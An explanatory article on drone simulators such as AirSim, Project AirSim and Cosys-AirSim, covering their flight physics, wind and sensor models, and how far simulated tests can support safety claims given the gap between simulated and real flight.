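# Photorealistic Simulators for Testing Drone Safety and the Gap Between Simulated and Real Flight

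## How a simulated flight works and what it can show

A drone simulator calculates how a drone would move and what its sensors would measure, so that engineers can test the drone's software without a real flight. Photorealistic simulators also draw the surroundings in enough detail to replace images from a real camera. Autonomous drones need these images because they fly without a human pilot and often navigate by camera. Many photorealistic simulators use video game engines for their graphics. One such engine, Unreal Engine by Epic Games, renders realistic scenes in real time and detects collisions between objects. A plugin (an add-on program) then simulates the parts a game engine lacks, such as propellers, drag, a barometer and a satellite-positioning receiver. One widely used plugin is AirSim, which Microsoft released as open-source software in 2017.

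In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give cost, safety and repeatability as reasons to test drones in simulation. In a simulator, an engineer can cut the GPS signal over a crowded street, watch the drone crash, change one line of code and cut the signal again at the same point in the flight. But Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial developers skip simulation and go straight to real flights because they lack the time or equipment.

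### One time step around the loop

An autonomous drone commonly carries two computers. One is a small board that runs the autopilot, low-level software such as the open-source PX4 that stabilises the drone and turns commands into motor signals. The other, called the companion computer, runs perception and planning and sends commands to the autopilot. Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017) built their simulator, *AirSim*, around this division.

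As a drone flies down a simulated street towards a lamp post at 10 metres per second, AirSim stores the drone's exact position, orientation, velocities and accelerations at every instant, along with the local gravity, air pressure and magnetic field. Sensor models add noise and drift to these values, so that the simulated gyroscope or barometer has roughly the same errors as a real one. Unreal creates the camera image by drawing the street from the position of the drone's lens.

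The companion computer receives the image, and its software searches for obstacles, updates a map and plans a path. If it detects the lamp post, it sends the autopilot a new waypoint a little to the left. The autopilot uses the motion sensors to estimate the drone's tilt and speed, compares them with those the new path requires, and computes a signal for each motor.

AirSim sends the signals that would spin a real drone's propellers to a vehicle model, which calculates the thrust and twisting force each propeller would produce. The physics engine adds drag, friction and gravity, then computes the drone's position and motion one step later. Shah and colleagues designed the engine to run 1,000 steps a second, so the drone in this example advances one centimetre per step.

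Unreal then moves the drone's body to its new position, checks whether it touches anything and draws the next image. Games typically show 30 to 60 images a second. At that rate, the physics engine completes about 15 to 35 steps between images, so the drone travels 15 to 35 centimetres before the companion computer gets a new one. If the drone clips the lamp post, Unreal sends the point of contact, the direction of the surface and the depth of the overlap to AirSim's physics engine, which calculates the bounce.

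Timing errors can make a simulated flight misleading. If the computer stutters while drawing a heavy scene, an autopilot that keeps its own clock gets its readings late, and the drone may wobble for reasons unrelated to its design. The PX4 developers address this with a procedure called lockstep, which they set up for two other simulators, Gazebo and jMAVSim. The simulator sends a time-stamped sensor message, then waits while the autopilot performs one round of estimation and control and returns a motor message. Because both programs share a simulated clock, they can run faster than real time, by a factor of around 6 to 10 on a powerful desktop computer and 3 to 4 on a notebook, according to the PX4 guide. A photorealistic city is unlikely to run that fast on the same machine, since the guide's example is jMAVSim, which has no objects in its world, according to Shah and colleagues.

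### Software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Engineers can include more or less of the real drone in this loop. In a software-in-the-loop test, the drone's real software runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated world. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the drone's real onboard electronics process simulated sensor data, with the autopilot board on a desk and connected by a cable. PX4 has a mode for this that blocks all motors but leaves the internal software fully operational.

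Jiang and colleagues put software-in-the-loop tests first because they are easy to automate and repeat many times, and they reveal faults in perception, planning and control code. Tests with the real electronics in the loop then reveal other kinds of faults. A planner that takes 20 milliseconds on a desktop machine may take 200 on the drone's own processor, or a message may arrive garbled over the real cable. Jiang and colleagues say this stage also provides realistic sensor noise and actuator dynamics. That seems overstated for the usual PX4 setup, in which the simulator still supplies the sensor readings and the motors never turn.

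Hardware-in-the-loop testing also reduces realism, because the autopilot board runs in real time and the simulator cannot pause to finish a difficult calculation. Shah and colleagues therefore chose simpler models of the environment, including a magnetic field that treats the Earth as a perfect dipole. Testing with hardware may limit the choice of vehicles too. For Project AirSim, a successor to AirSim, IAMAI Simulations' *PX4 Autopilot Flight Controller* recommends software-in-the-loop testing, which works with every airframe in the simulator and makes the autopilot's code easier to modify and debug. The hardware version works with only one generic quadcopter, and IAMAI Simulations' *Using a PX4 Controller as Hardware-In-The-Loop (HITL)* lists only two autopilot boards that the developers have tried.

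Both kinds of test are more useful if they run the same software that will fly on the real drone. AirSim's programming interface is designed to allow this. The companion computer's code uses the same commands to request an image, read the vehicle's state or order a move, whether the drone is simulated or real. Shah and colleagues wanted developers to be able to move an algorithm from simulator to vehicle without changing it, and in their own experiments they used one control program to fly both. This removes a common source of error, a second version of the code written for the real drone. However, the inputs can still differ, and identical code that receives a cleaner image or a steadier gyroscope reading in simulation can still behave differently in the air.

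Jiang and colleagues therefore follow the two simulated stages with two real ones. Developers first fly the drone in a confined space with safety nets, tethers or motion-capture cameras, and then in the open, where wind, obstacles and people vary in unscripted ways.

### AirSim and its successors

Microsoft released AirSim for drones in February 2017 and added cars later that year. When it announced the cars, Microsoft described AirSim as a system for testing the safety of artificial intelligence. Developers could add the AirSim plugin to any Unreal project, including the ready-made environments on Unreal's marketplace. Artists had reconstructed many of these environments from photographs of real places.

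In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop updating AirSim immediately and turn to Project AirSim, a commercial product for the aerospace industry. XR Today's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* reported that the company would discontinue Project AirSim by 15 December 2023 and lay off its staff. The original AirSim code stayed public, and other groups had reason to take it over because it ran on Unreal Engine 4 and Epic had moved on to Unreal Engine 5.

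Project AirSim is now the successor to AirSim with the clearest signs of being maintained. IAMAI Simulations' *Welcome to Project AirSim* describes the company as a group of former AirSim engineers who continued the work after Microsoft stopped. They publish the code under an open-source licence. The company's *Project AirSim v0.2.0*, released on 1 June 2026, added support for Unreal Engine 5.7 and comes with four ready-made environments, including a city.

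Cosys-AirSim comes from Cosys-Lab, a research group at the University of Antwerp, which merged Microsoft's last public version of AirSim into its own. *Cosys-AirSim v3.3 for Unreal v5.5* most likely dates from April 2025, when Unreal 5.5 was the newest stable version. It is recent enough to be usable, but it is weaker evidence that the project is still active in late 2026.

It is harder to tell whether Colosseum is still being developed. Codex Laboratories' *Welcome to Colosseum, a successor of AirSim* describes it as a direct continuation of AirSim, and in 2024 Codex Laboratories' *Build Colosseum on Linux* recommended Unreal 5.3, which is now an old version. OpenSourceVideoGames, an outside group that kept its own copy of the code, archived that copy in April 2026 and sent its users to Project AirSim for better support, according to its *Welcome to AirSim*. That decision applied only to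 the group's copy, so it doesn't show whether Codex Laboratories still works on the original.

*Simulating UAVs In Unreal Engine* (Skyforest, 2026) describes PteroSim, a new simulator that runs real autopilot programs, calculates flight with a separate aerodynamics package called JSBSim, and renders images with Unreal Engine 5.

Upkeep matters for safety testing because the autopilot keeps changing as well. PX4's *AirSim Simulation* cautions that the original AirSim "may or may not work" with current versions of the autopilot. Project AirSim officially supports PX4 version 1.12.3, which is several versions old. A developer whose drone flies a newer PX4 can either risk an unsupported combination or test software that differs from the software on board, which defeats much of the purpose of the shared interface.

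### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world under matching conditions. More realistic images close only part of it. Epic Games, which sells photorealism, concedes in *UE5 is becoming the platform of choice for robotics simulation* (2026) that accurate physics, realistic sensors and proper modelling of the control loop are equally critical. For robots that walk or handle objects, the company adds, errors in contact forces or motors often cause failure well before differences in appearance do.

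Shah and colleagues measured the gap between real and simulated flight for AirSim in one small experiment. They entered the measured physical properties of a real quadrotor into the simulator, then flew the real and simulated vehicles with the same commands, in a circle with a radius of 10 metres and a square with sides of 5 metres. They compared the tracks by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either track to the nearest point on the other. It was 1.47 metres for the circle and 0.65 metres for the square. They thought wind, approximations in the vehicle model and accumulated calculation error may all have contributed.

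They called the tracks fairly close, and for developing algorithms they probably are. For safety, it depends on how much room the drone has around obstacles. A drone that clears a wall by a metre in simulation might hit it in reality if its track shifts by 1.47 metres. The Hausdorff distance also ignores time, so a drone that reaches the right place two seconds late still scores perfectly, even though the delay could put it in the path of a moving van. The experiment covered only two gentle manoeuvres by one vehicle, with no obstacles and mild wind.

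### Four claims a simulated test might support

How much the gap matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. They might use a simulated test to show that a failure is possible, that one drone is safer than another, that failures occur at a given rate, or that a drone is safe. Each of these conclusions requires more of the simulator than the one before.

Say a simulated drone hits a lamp post because low sun has washed out its camera image. For an engineer to conclude that a real drone could crash in the same way, the simulator only has to be right about how the glare hid the post and kept the drone from turning. A poor barometer model wouldn't matter. But the glare may be a quirk of the rendering, in which case the crash is a false alarm, a failure that occurs in simulation but not in the matching real flight. Seeing the same crash in a real flight would settle the question, but a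 safe flight would be weaker evidence because the failure may happen only some of the time. Some faults barely depend on realism. If the planning code divides by zero whenever a waypoint coincides with the drone's own position, a software-in-the-loop test finds the fault in the same code that will fly. Simulators are most reliable for finding faults like this. Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform* argues for AirSim partly on the grounds that a simulated collision costs next to nothing and still helps to improve the design.

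Comparing two drones demands more of a simulator, because its errors must not favour either drone. Errors that make both crash twice as often as they should leave the ranking intact. But suppose one drone navigates by GPS and the other by camera. Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, and Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the AirSim of 2017 did not simulate the loss of GPS quality near obstacles. The GPS drone would therefore get better reception in a simulated street than in a real one, and could rank as the safer drone even if it were the more dangerous in real flight. A comparison between two versions of the same drone that share their sensors and differ only in the planning code is much fairer, since most of the simulator's errors then affect both alike. The ranking can also change with the choice of scenarios, which are complete sets of test conditions: place, mission, obstacles,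 traffic, weather and faults.

A failure rate leaves no room for errors that cancel out between two drones. Write f(s) for the probability that the drone fails in scenario s, and w(s) for the share of real flights that take place under scenario s. The real failure rate p is then a weighted sum over all scenarios:

p = Σ w(s) · f(s)

To estimate the real crash rate, the simulator has to get f(s) right as an absolute number, and someone has to know w(s), which no simulator can supply. Suppose, for illustration, that strong gusts occur on 1% of real flights, and that the drone crashes on one in 10 gusty flights and one in 10,000 calm ones. The real rate is then about 1.1 crashes per 1,000 flights. A tester looking for trouble may well make half the simulated flights gusty and count about 50 crashes per 1,000, which is some 45 times too high even if every flight was perfectly realistic. Running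 a million flights instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

A drone is safe if its failure rate stays below some acceptable level in all the conditions it will meet, including those that nobody thought to simulate. Showing this is in one respect easier than estimating the rate, because the simulator can make conditions harsher than they really are. If the drone passes with the wind too strong and the sensors too noisy, the evidence that it can handle those hazards is stronger. But this helps only with hazards the simulator includes. Besides the loss of GPS quality, Shah and colleagues listed advanced wind effects, lens and camera noise, and richer collisions with the ground as things AirSim did not yet model in 2017. A drone can pass any number of simulated flights and still have a fatal weakness in one of these areas. The result is a missed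 failure, which is a failure that occurs in real flight but did not appear in simulation. More simulated flights of the same kind will not reveal it.

The result also depends on the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a simulated flight passed or failed. If the rule counts only collisions, a drone that narrowly misses a pedestrian's head at full speed passes. Microsoft Research suggests that AirSim could help verify control and perception software and potentially contribute to certification. It is reasonable to expect AirSim to contribute, but the flight comparison published by Shah and colleagues covers just one circle and one square. A safety argument would need comparisons in the conditions where drones actually crash.

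## Flight physics and wind

AirSim calculates a drone's motion from its motor signals using a short list of formulas, most of which are taught in introductory mechanics courses. Shah and colleagues published the formulas, so anyone can check what the simulator calculates and what it leaves out.

### From motor signal to new position

The calculation starts at the propellers. AirSim treats the drone as a rigid body, and each propeller exerts a force along its own axis. The thrust F and torque (twisting force) τ of one propeller are:

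F = C_T · ρ · n² · D⁴ · u

τ = C_P · ρ · n² · D⁵ · u / (2π)

Here ρ is air density, D is the propeller's diameter, n is its top rotation speed and u is the unitless control signal. The thrust coefficient C_T and the power coefficient C_P depend on the propeller's shape, and engineers measure them in wind tunnels.

Shah and colleagues state n in revolutions per minute, which must be a slip, because the coefficients only work with revolutions per second. Brandt and Selig (2011), in *Propeller Performance Data at Low Reynolds Numbers*, define the same coefficients and calculate power as 2πn times torque, which gives watts only if n is per second. The FlightGear wiki's *JSBSim Thrusters* also gives n in revolutions per second for this thrust formula. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, or 100 per second, a 25-centimetre propeller with a thrust coefficient of 0.1 produces about 4.8 newtons. Four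 of them can lift a 1.5-kilogram drone, which weighs 14.7 newtons. With n = 6,000 instead of 100, the formula gives 3,600 times as much thrust, about 17,000 newtons per propeller, which is enough to lift a car. The simulated drone of 2017 flew much like the real one, so the error is almost certainly in the paper's wording and not in the code.

Treating the thrust coefficient, C_T, as constant is a simplification. Brandt and Selig tested 79 small propellers, most of them 9 to 11 inches across. At a fixed rotation speed, thrust fell to zero as they increased the speed of the oncoming air. They also found that C_T rises with rotation speed. AirSim's formula includes neither effect, so a simulated drone that climbs fast keeps all the thrust it would have in a hover at the same rotation speed.

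Next comes drag, which grows with the square of speed v and acts against the motion:

F_d = ½ · ρ · v² · C · A

C is the drag coefficient and A is the drone's cross-section. AirSim estimates the drag on a spinning drone by approximating its body as a rectangular box and adding up the air resistance over the faces.

Newton's second law then gives the acceleration a, and Euler's equation gives the angular acceleration α:

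a = F_net / m + g

α = I⁻¹ · (τ_net − ω × (I · ω))

F_net is the sum of thrusts and drag, m is the mass and g is gravitational acceleration. ω is the rate of rotation, and I, the inertia tensor, describes how strongly the drone resists turning about each axis. The net torque τ_net includes the torque from each propeller's thrust about the centre of gravity, so extra thrust on the left side rolls the drone to the right. The subtracted term accounts for how rotation about one axis affects rotation about the others.

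Finally, AirSim moves the drone forward by one time step dt, a thousandth of a second, with a method called velocity Verlet:

v_new = v + ½ · (a + a_new) · dt

p_new = p + v · dt + ½ · a · dt²

A cruder method would drop the last term from the equation for the position p. For a drone that accelerates from rest at 2.5 metres per second squared, this would cause a position error after one second of about a millimetre at 1,000 steps a second, or about four centimetres at 30 steps a second, a common frame rate for games. These errors are tiny compared with the errors in the forces themselves. AirSim also reduces gravity with height, a change of 0.003% at 100 metres, because the correction takes little computation. Wind affects flight far more than this correction does, but the 2017 version did not simulate it.

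These formulas do not depend on the drone's appearance. Shah and colleagues' simulator stores the mass and propeller data in source files separate from the 3D model. If a developer swaps in the 3D model of a heavy delivery drone, it will still fly like the default quadrotor until someone edits those data.

### Holding position in wind

AirSim gained wind simulation in September 2020, when Microsoft accepted *Add Wind simulation*, a code change from an outside contributor, rajat2004 (2020). The first version calculated drag from the drone's motion and the force of the wind separately, then added them. A reviewer objected that drag depends only on the drone's velocity relative to the air. Because drag grows with the square of that velocity, the first version gives half the correct force for a drone flying at 10 metres per second into a 10 metre per second headwind (10² + 10² is half of 20²).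 The corrected code subtracts the wind from the drone's velocity before calculating drag, and wind affects the flight in no other way. Contributors tried the result with several autopilots, but nobody in the discussion compared it with a real flight.

To hold its position, a drone has to tilt into the wind until the sideways part of its thrust cancels the drag and the upward part supports its weight. The tilt angle θ satisfies tan θ = F_d / (m · g).

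A drone with a mass of 1.5 kilograms, a drag coefficient of 1 and an area of 0.02 square metres experiences a drag of ½ × 1.225 × 10² × 1 × 0.02, or about 1.2 newtons, in a wind of 10 metres per second. Dividing this by the drone's weight of 14.7 newtons gives the tangent of the tilt angle it needs to hold its position, which is about 5 degrees. At 20 metres per second the drag quadruples to 4.9 newtons and the tilt rises to about 18 degrees. These figures are fairly typical. The simulated drone in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) has a mass of 2.59 kilograms and a drag coefficient times area of 0.038 square metres, and the same calculation gives tilts of about 5 and 20 degrees.

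A steady wind is not especially hard to resist. At 20 metres per second, the drone in the example needs only about 5% more thrust than in still air. Sudden changes in wind are more dangerous. If the wind jumps from 10 to 20 metres per second while the drone is still tilted to resist the slower wind, the unbalanced force of 3.7 newtons pushes it about 30 centimetres downwind in the first half second.

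In *Dynamic System Identification, and Control for a cost effective open-source VTOL MAV* (2017), a small real drone hovered in a fan's steady airstream of 11 to 11.5 metres per second. Its position error barely changed, from 3.9 centimetres without the fan to 4.1 with it, but its error in following a path rose from 8.0 to 10.3 centimetres. The paper reports one result per task and condition. In the manufacturer's hardware-in-the-loop simulator, without wind, the position error on the same path was 10.8 centimetres and the heading error was 26 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees for the real drone. A simulator can therefore also make a drone look worse than it is.

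### How much the 2017 flights tested

In 2017, Shah and colleagues compared simulated flights with those of a real quadrotor built on a Flamewheel frame with a Pixhawk autopilot board. The Hausdorff distance between the real and simulated tracks was 1.47 metres for a circle, or 15% of its radius, and 0.65 metres for a square, or 13% of its side.

Matching tracks are weak evidence that the simulated forces are correct, because an autopilot that steers by position compensates for many force errors. At 5 metres per second, the drone in the worked example needs 1.2 degrees of tilt to overcome drag. If the simulator doubled the true drag, the autopilot would add another 1.2 degrees and the track would hardly change. Near a building in a 20-metre-per-second wind, the same error would add about 15 degrees, and the drone might run out of thrust or fail to tilt in time. Flying a circle and a square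 in mild wind does not expose such errors. Comparing tilt angles and motor signals would reveal more than comparing tracks, especially in fast flight or strong wind.

*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) reports a somewhat harder test in a different simulator, Flightmare. A real quadrotor and its simulated copy flew circles with a radius of one metre, taking eight, four and three seconds per circle. The fastest circle requires a tilt of about 24 degrees. Position errors in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.652 (p = 0.002). Under the usual formula, these figures imply about 20 pairs of measurements.

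The researchers concluded that the simulator captures real dynamics reasonably well, but the correlation is moderate, with simulated errors accounting for only about 43% of the variation in real ones. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the errors are similar in size. If every real error were exactly three times the simulated one, the correlation would be perfect, but a drone flown with the clearances that were safe in simulation could hit walls.

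### Wind between buildings

Real city wind differs from street to street. *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how wind speeds up around walls and roof edges, turns in street canyons and breaks into gusts behind irregular blocks. The researchers calculated these flows for Shanghai and Beijing and estimated how much closer the wind would bring a light drone to buildings and terrain.

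The team simulated short flights in pairs for each position and height. Both flights had the same starting point and heading, but only one included wind. The team then compared how close the two paths came to obstacles, treating each path as being as wide as the drone. The wind data combined 16 wind directions, weighted by how often each occurs, at heights from 60 to 340 metres.

The wind made little difference in the typical pair. The large effects clustered at the lower heights, mainly where the drone already had little room and where the wind changed sharply over a short horizontal distance. Average wind speed mattered less. A moderate wind beside a tower can be more dangerous than a strong wind above a river, where the drone has plenty of space.

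The study involved no real flights. Its grid cells are 20 metres wide, about the width of a street, and its lowest height is 60 metres, above the height at which a delivery drone would descend between houses. Cao and colleagues make no claims about accident probability, and developers cannot get a crash rate from their maps, though planners can use them to decide where to look more closely.

AirSim can't reproduce the sharp changes in wind on its own, because it applies the same wind everywhere. In the 2020 discussion, rajat2004 knew of no way to set different winds at different places. The two maintained successors use the same design. Cosys-Lab's *AirSim APIs* documents a single wind vector for the whole world, and IAMAI Simulations' *Client Documentation* describes a global wind velocity. Rain and fog are set separately and don't affect the wind.

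A developer can partly work around this limit with a script that looks up the drone's position in a table of precomputed winds and updates the wind vector as the drone moves. Giving each of several drones its own wind would require changing the physics engine. In either case, the simulator would still apply a single wind to the whole drone, although a gust at a street corner may hit the propellers on one side while those on the other are sheltered.

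Calculating the table of winds takes the most computing power. According to *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026), the best current method for cities is large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger swirls of air directly and approximates the smallest. Cao and colleagues used a version of it on a server with eight graphics processors. Averaged winds take less computing power, but in one study that Cao and colleagues review, Vuppala and colleagues found that they understated how far gusts pushed a winged aircraft sideways and how much control effort it needed. In another, Patil and García-Sánchez found that more detailed building shapes can enlarge the areas that a wind map marks as high-risk. A virtual city with simple blocks for buildings might therefore look safer than the real one, even with a good wind calculation.

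*A fast and automated approach for urban CFD simulations* (2025) tests a faster way to compute the wind loads on a drone in a city. It takes the wind from a city-wide calculation and applies it to a drone in a small virtual wind tunnel, then compares the loads with those from a slow simulation of the drone moving through the entire city.

Some simulators can test how an autopilot handles gusts, but their gusts don't depend on where buildings stand. Parrot's *Wind* documents settings for Sphinx, the drone maker's own simulator, in which wind can follow a formula over time or replay a medium or high-intensity gust in a loop. *RotorPy* (2023) presents a Python simulator with wind models and rotor aerodynamics, which its developers checked against aggressive flights by a real miniature drone, the Crazyflie.

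Even AirSim's uniform wind can be a demanding test if its changes are timed to disturb the drone. *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (2020) describes algorithms that choose the wind to disturb a hovering AirSim drone, and tests each algorithm from 15 random starts. The PX4 autopilot could damp some of the disturbance because the experiment capped the wind's strength, but one algorithm, MOTR, adapted to PX4 and kept disturbing the drone strongly.

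### Ground, wake, battery and contact

AirSim's formulas also leave out several effects that matter when a drone lands, flies near another drone or runs low on power. Textbook formulas can roughly estimate the size of these effects, but measurements on real drones could differ considerably.

Close to the ground, a propeller produces more thrust at the same motor speed because the surface blocks the air it pushes down, a phenomenon called ground effect. For a single helicopter rotor of radius R at height z, a standard approximation multiplies the thrust by 1 / (1 − (R/4z)²). A propeller 25 centimetres across gains about 7% at a height of 12.5 centimetres and under 2% at 25 centimetres. The gain would be noticeable on a small drone only in the last moments of a landing or when skimming a roof. The formula does not account for the way four propellers disturb one another's air.

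Downwash, the air that the propellers blow downwards, reaches much further. To stay up, the 1.5-kilogram drone with four 25-centimetre propellers has to accelerate the air beneath it to about 11 metres per second, so a second drone passing below would fly into a stiff downward breeze. The 2.59-kilogram drone described earlier has a drag coefficient times area of 0.10 square metres from above, so a wake that covered it completely would push it down with about 7 newtons, or 29% of its weight. In AirSim, the propellers push on their own drone but don't disturb the surrounding air, so one simulated drone can fly below another unaffected. A drone that drops straight down at roughly the speed of its own downwash can also lose thrust as it sinks into the disturbed air. AirSim misses this loss because it uses a constant thrust coefficient, so the descent looks safe in simulation.

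Battery sag is the fall in voltage as a battery drains or supplies a high current. Lower voltage reduces the propellers' top speed, and thrust falls with the square of that speed. In the earlier example, the four propellers could produce at most 19 newtons. If sag cut their speed by a sixth, the maximum would fall to about 13 newtons, which is less than the drone's weight, so the drone would sink. Most drones have more spare thrust, but a heavy parcel or a strong wind uses some of it. AirSim's thrust formula has a fixed top speed, so the simulated drone can produce as much thrust at the end of a flight as at the start. Project AirSim, from IAMAI Simulations, includes a battery sensor, but reporting the charge does not by itself reduce the motors' thrust. The drone game Liftoff has separate models for the battery, motors, propellers and frame, which its developer says are based on real test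 data.

AirSim's physics engine treats a collision as a bounce between rigid objects with friction. A real propeller that clips a branch may shatter, or stop and flip the drone over. The simulator is therefore much better at detecting a collision than at predicting what happens next, such as whether the drone recovers or falls on someone.

Developers who need these effects can replace the physics. Microsoft's *What's new* lists support for an external physics engine from April 2021. For Project AirSim, IAMAI Simulations' *Matlab Physics for Drones* explains how to connect a flight model with up to eight rotors and eight control surfaces, written in Simulink, a commercial modelling program. Developers still have to build that model and fit it to flight data. Because the physics can be replaced, a test report that names only "Project AirSim" doesn't identify which physics model was used.

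### An octorotor in simulated and real wind

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) tested how well a controller trained in simulated wind works outdoors. Disturbance rejection means staying on course when something pushes the drone away. The Vanderbilt University team used an open-source Python simulator, not AirSim, and modelled a 10.66-kilogram octorotor (a drone with eight propellers).

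Their method adds a learned correction to a conventional controller. Every half second, a neural network uses the drone's motion, its distance from the planned line and an estimate of the wind's push to adjust the target velocity by up to one metre per second in each horizontal direction. The team trained the network by trial and error on simulated square routes with random winds, rewarding it for staying close to the line.

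They then flew a real octorotor of similar size and weight five times at Fort Devens, Massachusetts. Four flights followed an E-shaped route and one followed a longer, more winding route. To estimate the wind, they let the drone drift without position commands and used its average velocity as the wind velocity. They added those winds and random turbulence to the simulator, where they flew the E-shaped route twice and the longer route once.

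| Route | Flights | Mean deviation | Maximum deviation | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, real | 4 | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| E, simulated | 2 | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Long, real | 1 | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |
| Long, simulated | 1 | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |

The figures for the E route are averages over its flights. Coursey and colleagues summarise the increase in deviation as around 100%, but by their own figures it is nearer 140%, since the real drone strayed about 2.4 times as far as the simulated one on both routes. They add that the gap may be acceptable because no flight strayed more than 5 metres from the line, but on the long route the drone came within about a centimetre of that limit. If the test oracle required the drone to stay within 2 metres, the E route would be a missed failure, because the drone would pass in simulation and clearly fail outdoors.

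Software differences may explain more of the gap than wind physics. In simulation the drone always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned it towards each new waypoint. Coursey and colleagues compared the recorded measurements one by one and found that heading was among those that differed most. Neural networks they trained on the simulated flights predicted the real ones worst when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. The real drone also ran the ArduPilot autopilot, which the simulator only imitated.

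The team did not rerun the simulation with a turning drone, so the share of the gap due to heading is unknown. The flights also did little to test the wind model, because the wind was only about 1 metre per second on the E route shown in the flight plots and 4 on the long route. Coursey and colleagues recommend further real flights in more extreme wind.

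## Cameras, lidar and motion sensors

Even a perfect model of the forces on a drone is of little use if the drone's software receives unrealistic sensor readings. A simulator has to compute sensor readings from its exact virtual world and then add errors like those of real sensors.

### From scene to image

Unreal stores a street as meshes, surfaces made of small triangles. For each image, it projects the triangles onto a flat plane in front of the virtual lens and keeps the nearest surface at every pixel. An object of width W at distance Z is f · W / Z pixels wide in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. CARLA's *Sensors reference* gives the default camera in CARLA, a driving simulator also built on Unreal, an image 800 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, so f is 400. At that setting, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers four pixels at 50 metres, and a cable one centimetre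 thick covers 0.4 of a pixel at 10 metres. A real sensor adds up all the light that falls on a pixel, so the cable always darkens it slightly. A game engine that samples only a few points per pixel may draw the cable in one image and miss it in the next.

Each surface has a material that sets its colour, its roughness and whether it reflects like metal. Unreal calculates which points are in shadow and how bright each point looks from the lens, based on its material and the direction and strength of the light. Shah and colleagues chose Unreal partly for its physically based materials, reflections and shadows. To run in real time, a game engine has to approximate much of this, especially light that bounces between several surfaces.

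Users choose the lighting in a simulator through its settings. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) describes using Unreal 5 to light virtual streets in Colosseum, one of AirSim's successors. The researchers adjusted the sun, sky, clouds and overall colour balance. For bad weather, they started from the lighting that came with each environment, then dimmed the sun, cooled the colours and thickened the clouds. The resulting images are plausible, but nobody measured the light in a real street to set these values, and a test of whether low sun blinds a camera depends on them.

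### What a real camera adds

The rendered image shows what a perfect camera would record at a single instant. Real lenses make straight lines look curved, especially near the edges of the image. Navigation software normally corrects for this distortion, so a simulator that leaves it out doesn't test the correction code.

A real camera also needs time to adapt to changes in brightness. When a drone leaves the shade of a tower, the image may stay washed out until the automatic exposure adjusts. If that takes half a second, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres with a degraded image.

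Rotation causes further errors. If a drone with the 800-pixel camera turns at 90 degrees per second and its shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds, objects near the centre of the image smear across about 6 pixels, which can make a thin cable invisible. Many cheap cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row from top to bottom. If that takes 20 milliseconds, the same turn makes a vertical lamp post lean by about 13 pixels. In dim light, random noise makes the image grainy. Dirt or a raindrop on the lens can hide the same patch of every image until someone cleans the lens.

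The 2017 version of AirSim simulated only the camera flaws that Unreal already offered, but later simulators offer more. A changelog on Safety CLI, a website that tracks software packages, lists motion blur, lens distortion and chromatic aberration (coloured fringes around edges) among the additions to Cosys-AirSim. Parrot documents automatic exposure, motion blur and the glow around bright lights for its Sphinx simulator, and CARLA has settings for lens distortion. Developers still have to match these settings to their own camera. Some effects are also still missing. For example, the Colosseum weather effects that Lenhard and colleagues used draw rain and snow in the air but put no droplets on the lens.

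### Motion sensors

An autopilot measures rotation with a gyroscope and acceleration with an accelerometer. Shah and colleagues give these formulas for the noise and drift that AirSim adds to the gyroscope's true value:

ω_out = ω + η_a + b_t

b_t = b_(t−1) + η_b

Here ω is the true rotation rate, η_a is noise that the simulator draws afresh for each reading, and b_t is a bias that drifts over time. In each time step dt, the bias changes by a random amount η_b with a typical size of b₀ · √(dt / t_a), where b₀ and t_a come from the sensor's data sheet or from measurements. These random changes partly cancel, so after a time T the bias has typically drifted by b₀ · √(T / t_a).

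The simulator models the accelerometer the same way, after accounting for gravity and converting the acceleration to the drone's own axes. If nothing corrects it, a constant bias of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.1 × 10², or 5 metres, after 10 seconds. Autopilots therefore keep correcting the motion sensors with GPS, cameras or other instruments.

Shah and colleagues compared this model with a real sensor, an InvenSense MPU 6000, using variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

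| Sensor and state | Simulated variance | Real variance | Real ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope, at rest | 2.47 × 10⁻⁷ rad²/s² | 6.71 × 10⁻⁷ rad²/s² | 2.7 |
| Accelerometer, at rest | 0.000178 m²/s⁴ | 0.000193 m²/s⁴ | 1.1 |
| Accelerometer, in flight | 0.00175 m²/s⁴ | 9.46 m²/s⁴ | about 5,400 |

At rest, the real and simulated accelerometers behaved almost identically. In flight, the real one's readings had a standard deviation of 3.1 metres per second squared, nearly a third of gravity, compared with 0.04 for the simulated one. Shah and colleagues think the likely cause is airframe vibration from the motors, which AirSim did not model. The figures come from a single vehicle, and another drone might vibrate much less or much more. The team published no in-flight comparison for the gyroscope.

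An autopilot can filter out much of this vibration, but a simulator that leaves the vibration out can't test the filter. Sampling makes the problem worse. If the frame vibrates 1,005 times a second and the autopilot reads the sensor 1,000 times a second, the readings look like a slow sway at five cycles a second, and the autopilot might try to correct a movement that isn't happening. A drone with a badly mounted sensor could therefore fly smoothly in AirSim and wobble or crash outdoors.

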